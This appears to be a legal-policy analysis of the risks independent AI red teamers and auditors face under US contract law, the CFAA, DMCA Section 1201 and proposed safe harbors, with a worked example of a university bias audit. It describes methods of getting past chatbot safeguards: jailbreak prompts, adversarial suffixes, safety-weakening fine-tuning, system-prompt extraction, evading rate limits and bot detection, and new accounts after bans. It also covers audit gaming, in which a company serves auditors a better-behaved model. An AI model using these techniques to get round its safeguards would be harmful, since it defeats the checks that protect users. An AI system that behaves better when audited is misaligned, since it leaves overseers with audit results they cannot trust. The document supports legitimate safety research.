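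A researcher with an ordinary account uses credentials that the company issued, pays for the service and does not sell access. The stolen keys alone would normally be enough for a CFAA claim, so a win for Microsoft would not do much to settle whether testers break the law by evading safeguards from their own accounts. But Microsoft also accused the defendants of evading safeguards, and a company suing a red teamer could make the same allegation.

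### Defenses against a suit

An anti-SLAPP law is the best defense against a company that sues to punish a critical report. In California, a defendant who wins an anti-SLAPP motion can recover legal fees. But Breyer noted that the state's statute does not apply to federal claims, so a company can preserve part of its case by adding a claim under the CFAA. A California appeals court has also held that the statute does not cover claims made in arbitration.

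Protection also depends on where the company sues, and a tester who publishes worldwide cannot assume that a Californian company will sue in California. The federal appeals court for Texas has refused to apply that state's anti-SLAPP law in federal court. X sued Media Matters, another watchdog, in federal court in Texas in 2023 over a report on ads that appeared next to neo-Nazi posts. It also sued Media Matters in Ireland. In December 2025, the Ninth Circuit lifted an order that had blocked the Irish case, because Media Matters had waited too long to ask for a move to California (Varona, 2025, *X Can Still Sue Media Matters In Ireland, 9th Circ. Rules*).

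Defendants can also argue preemption, because federal copyright law overrides state law claims that amount to private copyrights. In May 2024, Judge William Alsup dismissed on this ground X's contract claims against Bright Data, a company that sells scraped data. X's users owned the posts, and Alsup reasoned that X could not use its terms to control copying that copyright law left to those users. Other courts are more willing to enforce contracts. In 1996, the federal appeals court in Chicago enforced a license that restricted the use of phone listings, even though copyright did not protect the listings.

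For chatbot testers, a preemption defense would work best against a clause that forbids copying or publishing answers. OpenAI gives customers whatever rights it has in the output, so it would have trouble claiming control over copying. The defense would be much weaker against a ban on false registration details or unsolicited safety testing, because those clauses are not about copying.

Another defense comes from the Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016, which voids clauses in standard-form contracts that prohibit or penalize an individual customer's review, "performance assessment" or similar analysis of a product. A report on how a chatbot answered a set of questions fits that description well. If a company interpreted its clause on reputational harm as a ban on critical reports, an individual tester could argue that the clause was void to that extent. The act also casts doubt on Google's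 ban on disclosing output from preview products, at least for individual customers.

The act protects individuals who are parties to the contract, so a university or campaign group that holds an account in its own name may not qualify. It covers the review but not the method behind it, so a company could accept publication and still sue over the script that collected the answers. The act also makes an exception for confidential commercial information, which a company might invoke if a report printed its hidden system prompt.

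New York's attorney general had earlier sued over a similar clause. Network Associates, which made McAfee antivirus software, barred customers from publishing reviews or benchmark results without its permission, and it had used the clause to object to a magazine's unfavorable comparison of security products. In 2003, a New York trial court ruled that the clause was deceptive because its reference to "rules and regulations" could have led customers to think that a law prohibited reviews. The ruling is therefore a narrow precedent, and a company that plainly presented its ban as a contract term could argue that it does not apply. Since 2016, the federal act has given individual customers a stronger argument.

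### State computer laws and trespass

States have their own computer crime statutes, and some let companies sue. The most important is section 502 of California's Penal Code, because many AI companies are based there. Section 502 makes it a crime to knowingly access a computer and, without permission, take, copy or use its data. A company that sues under it must show some damage or loss, but not the $5,000 that the CFAA usually requires. In its settlement, hiQ conceded that LinkedIn could establish liability under section 502 based partly on the false accounts.

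The Ninth Circuit has limited that statute in a way that helps testers who use scripts. In *Oracle v. Rimini Street* (2018), a software support company used automated tools, which Oracle's terms prohibited, to download files it was generally allowed to take. The court held that using a forbidden method to take permitted data did not violate section 502. A chatbot's answers to a customer seem to be permitted data. Other states word their statutes differently, so a team with members in several states cannot rely on California's rule alone.

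Companies sometimes add a claim for trespass to chattels, a civil wrong that covers interference with someone's movable property. In 2003, California's Supreme Court rejected such a claim by Intel against a former employee who had sent mass emails to its staff, because the messages had not damaged Intel's computers or impaired how they worked. Chatbot tests also rarely damage a company's computers or impair how they work.

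### The worked example in a civil suit

The university team's clearest breach is its use of a script in the app. The company would still have to identify a loss. It was paid the normal price for 40 accounts, unless they were free, and spent little on computing 4,000 answers. It has a stronger claim for the staff time spent tracing the accounts, but it would have to show that the team should have foreseen that cost when it signed up.

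The company's largest possible loss would come if the published report found political favoritism and business customers canceled their contracts. The team could hardly deny knowing that such a finding would embarrass the company. The team's best response would be that courts do not normally award reputation damages for breach of contract, and that the company can sue for defamation if it thinks the report is false. In California state court or a federal court that follows Breyer, the team could also file an anti-SLAPP motion, since it collected the answers for a report on a matter of public interest.

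Sending the batch of forbidden prompts is a second breach the company could sue over, but it adds little to the company's losses as long as the team keeps the misinformation private. Sharing logins would be a needless risk, since X's claims about Brandwatch all arose from a borrowed login. The team can avoid similar claims by using only accounts opened by its own members.

If the team returned after the suspensions, the company would have a much better case for an injunction. It could show that the team had evaded a milder remedy and that damages would not stop the team from returning again. The judge could bar the team from the service and perhaps order it to delete answers collected after the suspensions.

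The researchers should also find out beforehand who would pay for a defense. Each accepts the terms personally when opening an account, so the company could sue them as individuals as well as the university. Edelson and McCoy's lawyers represented them in their personal capacities. A written promise from the university to cover legal costs would not weaken the company's claim, but it would keep the team from having to withdraw a sound report because its members could not afford to defend it.

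## Copyright law's ban on circumvention and the refused AI research exemption

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which Congress passed in 1998 to fight digital piracy, bans circumvention. A company that cannot prove its losses from a test might prefer to sue under this law because it allows damages without that proof. In 2023 and 2024, AI researchers and their supporters asked the US Copyright Office for an exemption from the ban. The office recommended against one, mainly because it thought the ban did not apply to their work.

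### What Section 1201 forbids

Section 1201 generally makes it illegal to circumvent a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. A measure does this if, in its ordinary operation, a person can reach the work only by applying information, a process or a treatment with the copyright owner's authority. In the standard example, a password check, the password is the information. A person circumvents a measure if, without the owner's authority, they descramble or decrypt a work or otherwise "avoid, bypass, remove, deactivate, or impair" the measure. Separate provisions ban supplying tools designed mainly for circumvention.

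Anyone injured by a violation can sue, whether or not they own the copyright. Instead of proving losses, the plaintiff can ask for between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention. The total depends heavily on how a judge counts acts. If the judge counted the use of each of the 40 accounts in the worked example as one act, the range would be $8,000 to $100,000. If the judge counted each of the 4,000 prompts, it would be $800,000 to $10 million.

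A violation is a crime only if the person acts willfully and for commercial advantage or private financial gain. A first offense carries up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $500,000, or both. The criminal provisions do not apply to nonprofit libraries, archives, educational institutions or public broadcasters. An unpaid campaigner also faces little risk of prosecution, but the risk is less clear for a freelance journalist who sells the resulting story.

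Courts disagree about whether circumvention must be connected to copyright infringement to be illegal. The Federal Circuit, a specialized appeals court, required a connection in a 2004 case about garage door openers. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, rejected that requirement in 2010. If an AI company sues a tester in California, the tester therefore cannot rely on the defense that they infringed no copyright.

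The statute has permanent exemptions, but the one for security testing requires the permission of the computer's owner or operator. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can add temporary exemptions on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. The Register must consult the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). Supporters of an exemption have to prove that the ban is hindering lawful uses of a class of works, or probably will within three years. A temporary exemption covers only the act of circumvention, so supplying a tool for it can still be illegal.

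### Why AI researchers were worried

An AI service runs on software, and copyright probably protects some of it. A login page, a rate limit (a cap on how many requests a customer can send in a given time) and a safety filter affect what a customer can do with that software. A company could argue that a tester who rewords a forbidden question until it passes the filter has bypassed a technological measure. It could make a similar argument about someone who returns after a ban with a new email address. HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* discusses that worry and the use of proxies (relay servers that hide where a connection comes from).

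A temporary exemption already protects good-faith security research, but it does not clearly cover tests for bias, and neither does the Justice Department's promise to security researchers. The exemption also applies only to programs on a lawfully acquired device, or on a computer whose owner or operator has authorized the research. A tester with an ordinary account has not acquired the company's servers and usually has not asked permission.

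### From bias to trustworthiness

Jonathan Weiss began the proceeding by petitioning for permission to circumvent access controls on generative AI models solely to research bias, according to the Register's recommendations in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024). The office labeled the request Class 4. HackerOne, OpenPolicy and the Hacking Policy Council, a group that campaigns for legal protection of security research, wanted to cover other harmful outputs too, such as sexual imagery and copyright infringement. Some also wanted to include AI systems that do not generate content.

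A group of academics, including several of Longpre's coauthors, joined them and suggested calling the subject "trustworthiness" research instead of "alignment" research. Weiss endorsed the broader proposal but did not take part in the hearing.

The additions made the proposal more useful but also easier to criticize. Opponents included ACT, a trade association for app makers, and the bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs. The licensing bodies feared that an exemption for any device running AI could cover disc players and televisions. Bloomberg Law's *AI Hacking Exemption Strongly Opposed by Tech, Publishing Groups* (2024) reported that opponents, including the Motion Picture Association, also warned of piracy and cyberattacks.

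The transcript of the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Public Hearing* (2024) records a more damaging argument from a lawyer for a coalition called Joint Creators II. If researchers were abandoning projects for fear of breaking a service's terms, the lawyer argued, an exemption would not help, because the office "can't immunize researchers" from contract liability. The coalition also complained that supporters had not identified the technological measures they needed to circumvent.

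Supporters answered with the examples of account requirements, rate limits and safeguards on model outputs. In August 2024, the Hacking Policy Council (2024) and the academics met with the office again. They cited the many signatures on an open letter calling for safe harbors as evidence that legal uncertainty was discouraging research.

The Justice Department's computer crime section wrote to the Copyright Office in April 2024 to stress the value of research into the trustworthiness and safety of AI. Senator Mark Warner sent a similar letter in May. NTIA went further in September, recommending an exemption and proposing to drop the requirement that the tester own the device or have its operator's permission. The supporters' draft had kept that requirement, which would have made the exemption useless for unannounced tests of a hosted service.

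### What the Register thought of each technique

Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, published her recommendations in October 2024. She limited her analysis to good-faith research on hosted generative AI because the exemption's supporters had given no evidence that Section 1201 was hindering work on other systems. She then considered the research methods they had described.

| What the tester does | The Register's view | Her main reason |
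|---|---|---|
| Opens a new account after a ban, or breaks the terms while using a valid login | Outside Section 1201 | A valid login does not bypass a password check |
| Slows a script to stay within a rate limit | Outside | The tester is complying with the limit |
| Switches internet addresses to avoid a rate limit | Probably outside, on thin evidence | A similar block did not control access in an earlier case |
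| Writes a jailbreak prompt | Probably outside | The system handles it like any other prompt |
| Adds seemingly random text that makes a model abandon its training | Probably outside, but the example closest to traditional circumvention | It may impair the training no more than clever wording does |
| Retrains a hosted model on new examples, which weakens its safeguards | Probably outside | Harmless retraining can have the same effect by accident |
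| Hacks the login system | Possibly a violation | Password checks control access |

Perlmutter's view on new accounts has the strongest support, because most federal trial courts that had considered the question held that using valid credentials without permission is not circumvention. She added that her finding that this statute does not cover the conduct was not an endorsement of it.

She excluded safeguards for two reasons. First, a filter does not require customers to supply anything in particular to reach a work, since an almost unlimited variety of prompts will get through. Second, a jailbreak prompt defeats the purpose of a safeguard without disabling the technology itself.

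The second reason is the weaker one. The statute includes the word "avoid," which in ordinary English covers wording a question to slip past a filter. A tester's better defense is that there is no copyrighted work behind the filter. The filter stops the model from writing certain new text, and US copyright generally does not protect text that a machine wrote by itself. Perlmutter did not settle which works were at issue, and she noted that it was unclear whether copyright protects AI models or whether customers of a hosted service gain access to them.

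NTIA agreed with her about accounts and rate limits but disagreed about some jailbreaks. It thought a tester who used a jailbreak to extract a model's system prompt would be circumventing a technological measure. This is plausible because the system prompt, unlike an answer the model generates, already exists and the company is trying to hide it. The company would still have to show that the prompt was original enough for copyright protection.

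### Why she refused

Perlmutter accepted that the research was valuable and probably did not infringe copyright. She refused the exemption because supporters had not shown that Section 1201 was the obstacle to the research. A company that controls a hosted service can suspend an account even if copyright law permits the research, and an exemption would not restore the account.

The evidence in the U.S. Copyright Office's record mostly supports Perlmutter on that point. *Masterkey*, a study of jailbreak prompts, left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main experiment partly because repeated attempts led to suspension, and did not mention Section 1201 as a reason. It also tested chatbots from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google without reporting any trouble. Reid Southen finished his Midjourney project from new accounts, and there was no evidence that the company had threatened him with a Section 1201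 claim. Perlmutter also quoted Longpre and colleagues' own warning that legal protection alone does not prevent suspensions.

Perlmutter was less persuasive on whether the law deterred research. Academics told the office that possible liability under Section 1201 discouraged them, even apart from the risk of losing their accounts. NTIA believed them and argued that they might risk the penalties for breaking a contract but not the heavier ones in the statute. Perlmutter called the academics' statements vague because nobody had named a project that the law had stopped. Asking for specific examples is reasonable, but an abandoned project may leave no public trace.

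Perlmutter also worried that an exemption could backfire by implying that similar work without one was illegal. Even if supporters had proved their case, she would have had "significant reservations" about authorizing circumvention on other people's servers, partly because heavy testing could impose computing costs on the company. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, the office's general counsel said the office and NTIA disagreed because the office is bound by its statutory authority, while NTIA can advise on policy. The Librarian of Congress adopted Perlmutter's recommendations in full (U.S. Copyright Office, *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding*, 2024).

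### What the partial win is worth

Supporters did not get the exemption, but the Copyright Office did say in writing that their main techniques were probably legal under Section 1201. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office* described the reasons for the refusal as good news that researchers could use to answer legal threats. It cautioned that breaking encryption or digital copy protection could still violate the statute, and that the CFAA still applied.

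An exemption would have protected testers much more strongly, because defendants could have relied on it in court. Judges do not have to follow Register Perlmutter's opinion. The Supreme Court ended deference to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous statutes in June 2024, so a court can adopt her reasoning only if it finds it convincing. She also limited her conclusions to the evidence before her and often wrote that a technique was "unlikely" to be covered. If a court rejects her interpretation, which made an exemption seem unnecessary, testers will have no exemption to rely on.

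The Register's opinion may be most useful to a university facing damages. A court must waive damages for a nonprofit educational institution that proves it did not know, and had no reason to believe, that it was breaking Section 1201. A university that had read her analysis and used only the techniques she thought legal would have a good argument for a waiver. For other defendants, the court may reduce damages on the same ground but does not have to.

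Perlmutter's reasoning in October 2024 relied partly on her finding no indication that companies running hosted services had used Section 1201 to deter the kind of research supporters described. Two months later, Microsoft included a circumvention claim in its lawsuit over stolen Azure OpenAI keys. That case did not involve researchers, but it shows that an AI company will bring a Section 1201 claim when people evade its safeguards.

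### Lawsuits over bots

Lawsuits over scraping pose the most serious challenge to the Register's analysis. Google uses SearchGuard to keep automated programs away from its search results. internetcases explains that SearchGuard distinguishes people from bots with tools such as CAPTCHAs, the small puzzles websites ask visitors to solve. SerpApi sells a service that collects Google's results anyway. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), Reddit alleged that SerpApi got past SearchGuard with proxies and technology that mimics human behavior, and that the AI company Perplexity used the service to obtain Reddit posts.

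In July 2026, Judge Paul Engelmayer let Reddit's main circumvention claims proceed. MLex's *US judge allows Reddit anti-circumvention claims vs. Perplexity AI, SerpAPI* (2026) reports that he considered SearchGuard an access control, even though anyone can search Google without a password. He also held that the statute covers the kind of injury Reddit claimed, although the barrier belonged to Google. Whitford (2026), in *Reddit’s US claims against Perplexity AI, scraper survive under DMCA reading*, called this a broad interpretation. The case is at an early stage, and nobody has yet proved that SerpApi or Perplexity broke the law.

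The ruling is hard to reconcile with part of the Register's analysis. Perlmutter's discussion of switching internet addresses had cited a 2016 decision about a coupon website that blocked all traffic from certain providers. The block did not control access because the defendants could still reach the site through other providers. A CAPTCHA, by contrast, requires the visitor to complete a task before going further, which seems much closer to the "process" in the statute. Perlmutter did not consider bot detection of that kind.

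An older Ninth Circuit decision, *MDY Industries v. Blizzard* (2010), supports the same conclusion. MDY sold a program that played the online game *World of Warcraft* automatically and evaded Blizzard's bot-detection software. MDY's customers had paid for their accounts and had valid logins. The court still held MDY liable for supplying a circumvention tool, because the detection software controlled access to the copyrighted sights and sounds that players experienced in the game.

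A chatbot company would have more trouble identifying a protected work. Search Engine World's *Reddit’s DMCA Case Against Scrapers Survives, Despite Google’s Earlier Loss* reports that Google suffered a setback in its suit against SerpApi, where the court questioned whether the DMCA could protect search results built largely from public facts and other people's material. OpenAI would face a similar objection if it sued over ChatGPT's answers, because its terms assign them to customers. It might instead claim that its bot detection protects the copyrighted software behind the app. Courts remain split on who can sue and on what counts as a protective measure or as circumvention, according to Jenner & Block's *Google’s Scraping Suit Highlights Section 1201’s Expansive Reach*.

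These cases matter to a tester who uses a script to pose as a person, but they have little bearing on jailbreak prompts, which get past checks on what a customer asks.

### The next three-year cycle

The Copyright Office opened its next round of exemptions in June 2026 and took petitions until August 24. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for medical device repair, which will get a full review. The security research exemption should therefore continue until October 2030. Blaze and Bellovin requested its renewal in *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201*.

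AI research has no exemption to renew, so it would need a new one. The Copyright Office has sorted the new requests and the disputed renewal into ten classes. If AI research is among them, its supporters must file their evidence by December 7, 2026, and opponents have until February 22, 2027 to respond. Supporters could now argue that the Reddit ruling and Microsoft's complaint make liability more likely than it seemed in 2024. Evidence that a named researcher dropped a specific project because of Section 1201 would help them even more.

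### The worked example under Section 1201

Under the Register's reading, the university team could open its 40 accounts, state invented political views and send the batch of forbidden prompts without circumventing anything. The team should avoid prompts designed to extract the chatbot's hidden instructions, because the experiment doesn't need them and NTIA saw a violation in their use.

Simply signing up again after the suspensions and using the new logins would also fall outside Section 1201. But doing so remains the team's greatest risk under the CFAA and in a request for an injunction, so the Register's opinion is not a reason to do it.

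The script calls for more caution under the circumvention ban than under the CFAA. If the app never checks for bots, or the script runs through the API, the team has nothing to bypass. If the app does check, a program that solves CAPTCHAs or imitates human typing to avoid detection would resemble the tools in the SerpApi and Blizzard cases. It would be safer for a researcher to complete each check by hand, though the company could still object that the check was meant to keep scripts out.

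The team should also not publish any code that defeats bot detection, because the law separately bans supplying circumvention tools. It can publish the prompts, the answers and the rest of the code. Since each researcher opened accounts personally, the team should not assume that the university's protection from damages and prosecution covers its members.

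## The 2024 proposal for legal and technical safe harbors

Even if the CFAA or Section 1201 is interpreted in a tester's favor, an AI company can still sue the tester for breach of contract or close the tester's account. In March 2024, Shayne Longpre and 22 coauthors asked companies to promise not to take either step against researchers who follow published rules. They borrowed the idea from software companies' promises to outside hackers and from a draft law on social media research.

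### Precedents in software and social media

Many software companies publish a disclosure policy, which sets rules for how outsiders may test their systems, report flaws and publish them. They often promise not to sue anyone who follows the policy, and sometimes offer a payment, called a bug bounty, for reporting a flaw. Longpre (2024) said in an October talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, that Google pays upwards of $12 million a year in bounties.

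AI testers had much less to rely on. Longpre noted that someone who found an attack that worked on several companies' models might have to hunt for individual employees' email addresses to report it. A few AI companies offered safe harbors, but these mostly covered traditional security problems, such as breaking into someone's account, and did not cover tests for political bias.

The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech group at Columbia University, had already tried to extend the idea to social media. In 2018 it asked Facebook to add an exception to its terms for public-interest investigations that collect data automatically or use research accounts. Facebook considered the request for months and then refused, saying it could not distinguish good-faith from bad-faith uses of these tools.

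The institute then turned to legislation. *A Safe Harbor for Platform Research* (2022), by Alex Abdo and four coauthors, includes a draft bill that would block civil claims and criminal liability. The bill would protect automated collection, data that users donate, and research accounts like those the *Sandvig* researchers planned to open. A project would qualify only if it aimed to inform the public about a matter of public concern, protected users' privacy and did not materially burden the platform.

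Abdo and his coauthors chose to protect research projects rather than people with credentials. They argued that people without formal credentials do much useful research, and that letting platforms or the government decide who counts as a journalist would undermine the law. A court would decide afterward whether a project had met the conditions. The bill would let platforms keep their technical barriers and add new ones, but would protect a researcher who got past them.

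The bill would not have helped chatbot testers, because it defined a platform as a service where users interact publicly with one another. Longpre and colleagues kept the bill's basic design, in which anyone may claim protection and someone other than the company judges the tester's conduct afterward. But they addressed their proposal to companies instead of Congress and added protection for testers' accounts.

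### The open letter

An open letter accompanied the paper. DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024) reported over 100 signatures in the first days, and Stanford HAI later counted more than 350. The signers included the computer scientist Percy Liang, the investigative journalist Julia Angwin and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament.

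The letter asked for a legal safe harbor that would "indemnify" good-faith research and for independent reviewers to handle researchers' applications for access. To indemnify someone normally means to cover their losses, which none of the promises in the paper would do. The paper's first version also used "indemnify" in its summary. *Position* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), the version that appeared at a machine learning conference that July, replaced it with "protecting".

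### The legal safe harbor

Longpre and colleagues drafted wording for companies to adopt, in which a company would promise not to "threaten or bring any legal action" against anyone who does good-faith research and complies with the company's disclosure policy. Including threats is important because a lawyer's letter can end a project that a court would have allowed. The draft then lists four more specific promises.

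The company would not bring a claim under Section 1201 over technological measures that protect the services its policy covers. Another company could still bring a claim, as Reddit did over Google's SearchGuard.

The company would also declare that it considers the research "authorized" under the CFAA and similar state laws. This goes further than a promise not to sue, because although a prosecutor could still bring a case under the access provision, the tester could cite the company's written authorization in defense.

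That declaration is worded too narrowly, because it authorizes "your security research", while the rest of the proposal covers research into any unwanted behavior. The phrase probably came from software policies. If a company copied the wording, someone who audited its chatbot for political bias might have to argue that the audit was security research.

The company would waive any restriction in its terms of service or usage policy that would prohibit the research, but only for that research. This is the most valuable promise for the university team in the worked example because it would remove the basis for a contract claim over the script.

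Finally, if someone else took legal action against the tester, the company would "take steps to make known" that the research was done in good faith. That could help if a film studio sued over a character in a test image. The company would not have to pay for the tester's lawyer.

Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that these promises cover only civil liability. In some places it is a crime to knowingly generate certain content, especially images and video, even for a test. They recommend that governments issue guidance on such tests and, where appropriate, create safe harbors from prosecution.

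### The researcher's duties

The legal protection would cover tests of any behavior of the AI system, including output that the usage policy forbids. In return, the researcher would have to:

- test only the systems that the company's policy covers
- report flaws promptly
- keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, and not release them if that would break the law
- avoid other people's data, and on finding any, stop testing, report it and delete all copies
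- avoid violating privacy, disrupting systems, destroying data or making the service worse for users.

Most of these duties come from software security, where delaying publication gives the company time to fix a flaw before attackers learn about it. The delay makes sense for a prompt that extracts dangerous instructions, but less sense for an audit, because attackers can't exploit a report that a chatbot favors one political party. If a team reported such a finding on September 15 of an American election year, a 90-day delay would keep the details secret until December 14, weeks after the vote. A disclosure policy for AI would need a shorter delay, or none, for such findings.

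A requirement to report findings promptly can also interfere with a test. A red teamer who gets a dangerous answer on the first day would have to report it then, and the company could change the model before the red teamer sends the remaining prompts. But an audit team can finish testing before it has anything to report, because it has no finding until it compares the answers.

### Who decides what counts as good faith

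In early 2024, Meta and Anthropic each reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher was acting in good faith. Longpre and colleagues thought the most important condition of a legal safe harbor was that companies give up this discretion. A company that kept it could wait to see whether a study embarrassed it before deciding whether the researcher deserved protection, so researchers planning a test could not rely on the company's promise to protect them.

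The 2024 proposal would make protection depend on published rules, which is much fairer than leaving it to the company's discretion. But if the company sued anyway, the tester would still have to hire a lawyer and show in court that the test had followed the rules. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel (2025) make a proposal that is more favorable to testers. They argue that a company should refrain from legal action unless there is evidence that the researcher broke its rules.

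Companies have reason to want some discretion, because written rules cannot anticipate every abuse. Longpre and colleagues concede that definitions of good faith may have to evolve as AI creates new risks. A company could update its rules for future tests without judging past tests by an unpublished standard.

### The technical safe harbor

In a post announcing the letter, Longpre and colleagues warned that without protection from suspension, the risk of losing their accounts can keep well-meaning researchers from investigating flaws that malicious users exploit regardless of the terms.

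The technical safe harbor is worded more weakly than the legal one. The company would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize accounts used for good-faith research. It would also agree not to limit research on the grounds that the results might hurt its interests, and to reinstate any researcher it had wrongly penalized. Longpre and colleagues propose two ways to tell researchers from malicious users, one before the test and one after a suspension.

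Under advance approval, companies would let universities, government bodies or nonprofits decide which researchers get access. Each partner organization would receive its own API keys, authorize its own researchers and take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan had already acted as an intermediary for research on Meta's user data. Because a company could choose only a few friendly partners, the proposal would give a role in selecting them to the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a US program that shares computing and AI tools with researchers.

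Advance approval for an API key does not cover the app, so a researcher studying what ordinary customers see would need protection for app accounts too. The proposal does not address this limit.

The other route is an appeal after a suspension. The company would publish its criteria, answer within a set time and explain its decision, ideally with an independent reviewer. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* found in October 2024 that few developers had a sufficient appeals process. Appeals do not have to require advance approval, so a tester who used only this route could remain unknown to the company until a suspension.

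### The worked example under the proposal

An appendix to the paper, Appendix C, sketches a system that combines registration with appeals. Suppose the chatbot's developer has adopted it.

Before starting, the university team fills in a form listing the investigators, their affiliation (with proof such as a university email address and website), their API key, the research subject, the timeline and any sensitive topics that would violate the usage policy. Since the team is testing the app, it would presumably list its 40 accounts instead of a key. The team also states that it will request political misinformation in one batch of prompts.

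When that batch goes out, the company's automated systems flag eight accounts. The company looks for a matching registration. If there were none, it could suspend the accounts immediately. Because there is one, it checks three things:

1. Does the account belong to someone at a recognized academic or research institution?
2. Do the violations match the topics and dates on the form?
3. Is there any evidence that the researcher broke the disclosure policy, for example by publishing a flaw without telling the company first?

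The team passes, but if the company "still has concerns", it may suspend the accounts anyway and send its reasons to the university or the team's supervisor. This gives the company back some of the discretion that the legal safe harbor takes away, at least until an appeal.

The team then appeals, ideally to an impartial reviewer. The company may ask the department to confirm that it supports the work. Appendix C suggests a time limit of about 30 days.

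A suspension could damage the experiment even if the appeal succeeds. If the company suspends one account in a pair while the other keeps running, their answers may come from different versions of the model, a month apart. The team should therefore pause both accounts and rerun their prompts together once the suspended account is restored.

The appeal removes the main reason for the team's riskiest act, opening new accounts after a suspension. Opening them while an appeal was pending would also be hard to defend, since the team would be bypassing the process it had agreed to use.

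### Registration and unannounced tests

The legal safe harbor can protect a tester the company has never heard of, because nobody judges the tester's conduct until after the testing. A tester who registers under Appendix C, however, tells the company who is testing, when, on which subjects and through which accounts. The company could then give those accounts a better-behaved model than its customers get.

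Two papers analyze this risk mathematically. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) considers a company that must open a special interface for an auditor and can secretly put a fairer model behind it. The auditor cannot detect the switch from that interface's answers alone. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) considers a company that learns from an auditor's questions and then changes its model in its own favor. If the new model gives the same answers to those questions, repeating them will not reveal the change.

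These results show what a company could do, but there is no public evidence that an AI company has done it to a registered researcher. It has happened in the car industry, where Volkswagen's diesel cars passed the standard laboratory test for years until a third party tested them on the road (*Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*, 2025).

Registration could distort a test even if the company were honest. Longpre and colleagues at one point describe the technical safe harbor as keeping researchers' accounts from being "subject to moderation or suspension". If the company turned off its moderation filters for registered accounts, the team would be testing a product that nobody else has. For this kind of research, a company should leave its filters on and promise only not to suspend the account.

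The fairwashing paper's remedy is to compare the auditor's interface with a second source of data that the company does not control. The university team could adapt this by registering only ten of its 20 pairs. If the registered pairs showed much less political favoritism than the unregistered ones, the team would have reason to suspect special treatment. The unregistered accounts could still have the legal safe harbor, but the company could suspend them at any time.

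### A sealed registration

A neutral organization could reduce the conflict by keeping the registration sealed. The university team would file its plan, its members' names and its list of accounts with a nonprofit, which would at first tell the company nothing. If the company suspended eight accounts, the team could ask the nonprofit to release the plan and confirm that those eight were on its list. The company would learn that the testers were genuine and had written their plan before the suspension. The other 32 accounts would stay hidden unless the company could link them by payment details or internet addresses.

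The company could not be allowed to search the sealed list, because it could then check every customer against it. The tester would have to request the release, so some accounts would be suspended before the company knew they were used for testing. The company would also have to trust the nonprofit to verify identities, and the nonprofit might want protection in case a registered tester turned out to be a fraud.

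Several existing ideas include part of this arrangement. The partner-held API keys that Longpre and colleagues propose come closest, because the partner organization chooses the researchers and the company could see only the partner's key. But the key would still mark the prompts as research. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a pilot in which Google DeepMind knew about the evaluation but could not see the prompts that two outside evaluators sent to a Gemini model, or the model's responses.

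Others have proposed organizations that could hold sealed registrations. Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* describes a plan by Deb Raji, who later signed the open letter, for an independent board that would certify auditors and oversee audits. In 2022, a European working group called for an independent body to vet researchers and review their proposals for using social media data, according to Tech Policy Press' *Working Group Publishes New Draft Code for Researcher Access to Platform Data*. Neither proposal was designed to hide tests from the company being tested.

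### Malicious users and the cost of review

Facebook's reason for refusing a safe harbor in 2018 also applies to AI companies, since a criminal could claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues reply that a legal safe harbor protects only people who can later show that they followed the rules. Someone who used a chatbot to plan a fraud would not have reported a flaw to the company, and fraud would still be illegal.

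This answer works well for the legal safe harbor but less well for the technical one, because a company has to decide whether to suspend an account while someone may be using it to cause harm. A court's judgment a year later would come too late. The three-part check helps because a criminal would need a recognized institution and a plausible research plan. Leaving the filters on would also limit what an impostor could obtain.

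Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) go further in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, stating that safety testing brings no additional safety risks because foreign adversaries will find the flaws anyway. That claim is too strong, because while some attackers would find a given flaw on their own, others might learn of it only from a researcher's report.

Review also costs money. The open letter called for "simple policy changes", as quoted in ETCentric's *Researchers Call for Safe Harbor for the Evaluation of AI Tools*. Promising not to sue is simple, but reviewing suspensions at a company as large as Anthropic would mean finding the few researchers among hundreds of thousands of appeals. Registration would make them easy to find, and partner organizations could share the work, though universities would then bear some of the cost of overseeing a company's product.

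### Dangerous findings

Publishing a flaw after 90 days could be dangerous if the company has not fixed it by then. The same attack often works on several companies' models, so a tester who tells only one company may leave the others exposed. Longpre and Appel propose a central body that would pass each report to every affected company, set the delay before publication and handle requests for more time. They also want companies to accept anonymous reports, so that unannounced testers could meet the reporting duty.

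According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, an alleged jailbreak useful for hacking led the US government to shut down access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 days after its launch. The article argues that outsiders often have no way to report jailbreaks to developers, and that the public should learn of them when disclosure is safe. A safe harbor with a reporting duty would probably reduce the danger from jailbreaks, because a researcher who fears a lawsuit may tell nobody or post the finding anonymously.

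### Testers without an institution

The first part of the Appendix C check would exclude many of the people the proposal is meant to help. Reid Southen, the artist Midjourney suspended, would have failed it unless an institution had sponsored him. Freelance journalists would have the same problem, and a campaign group such as CCDH would pass only if the company and NAIRR recognized it.

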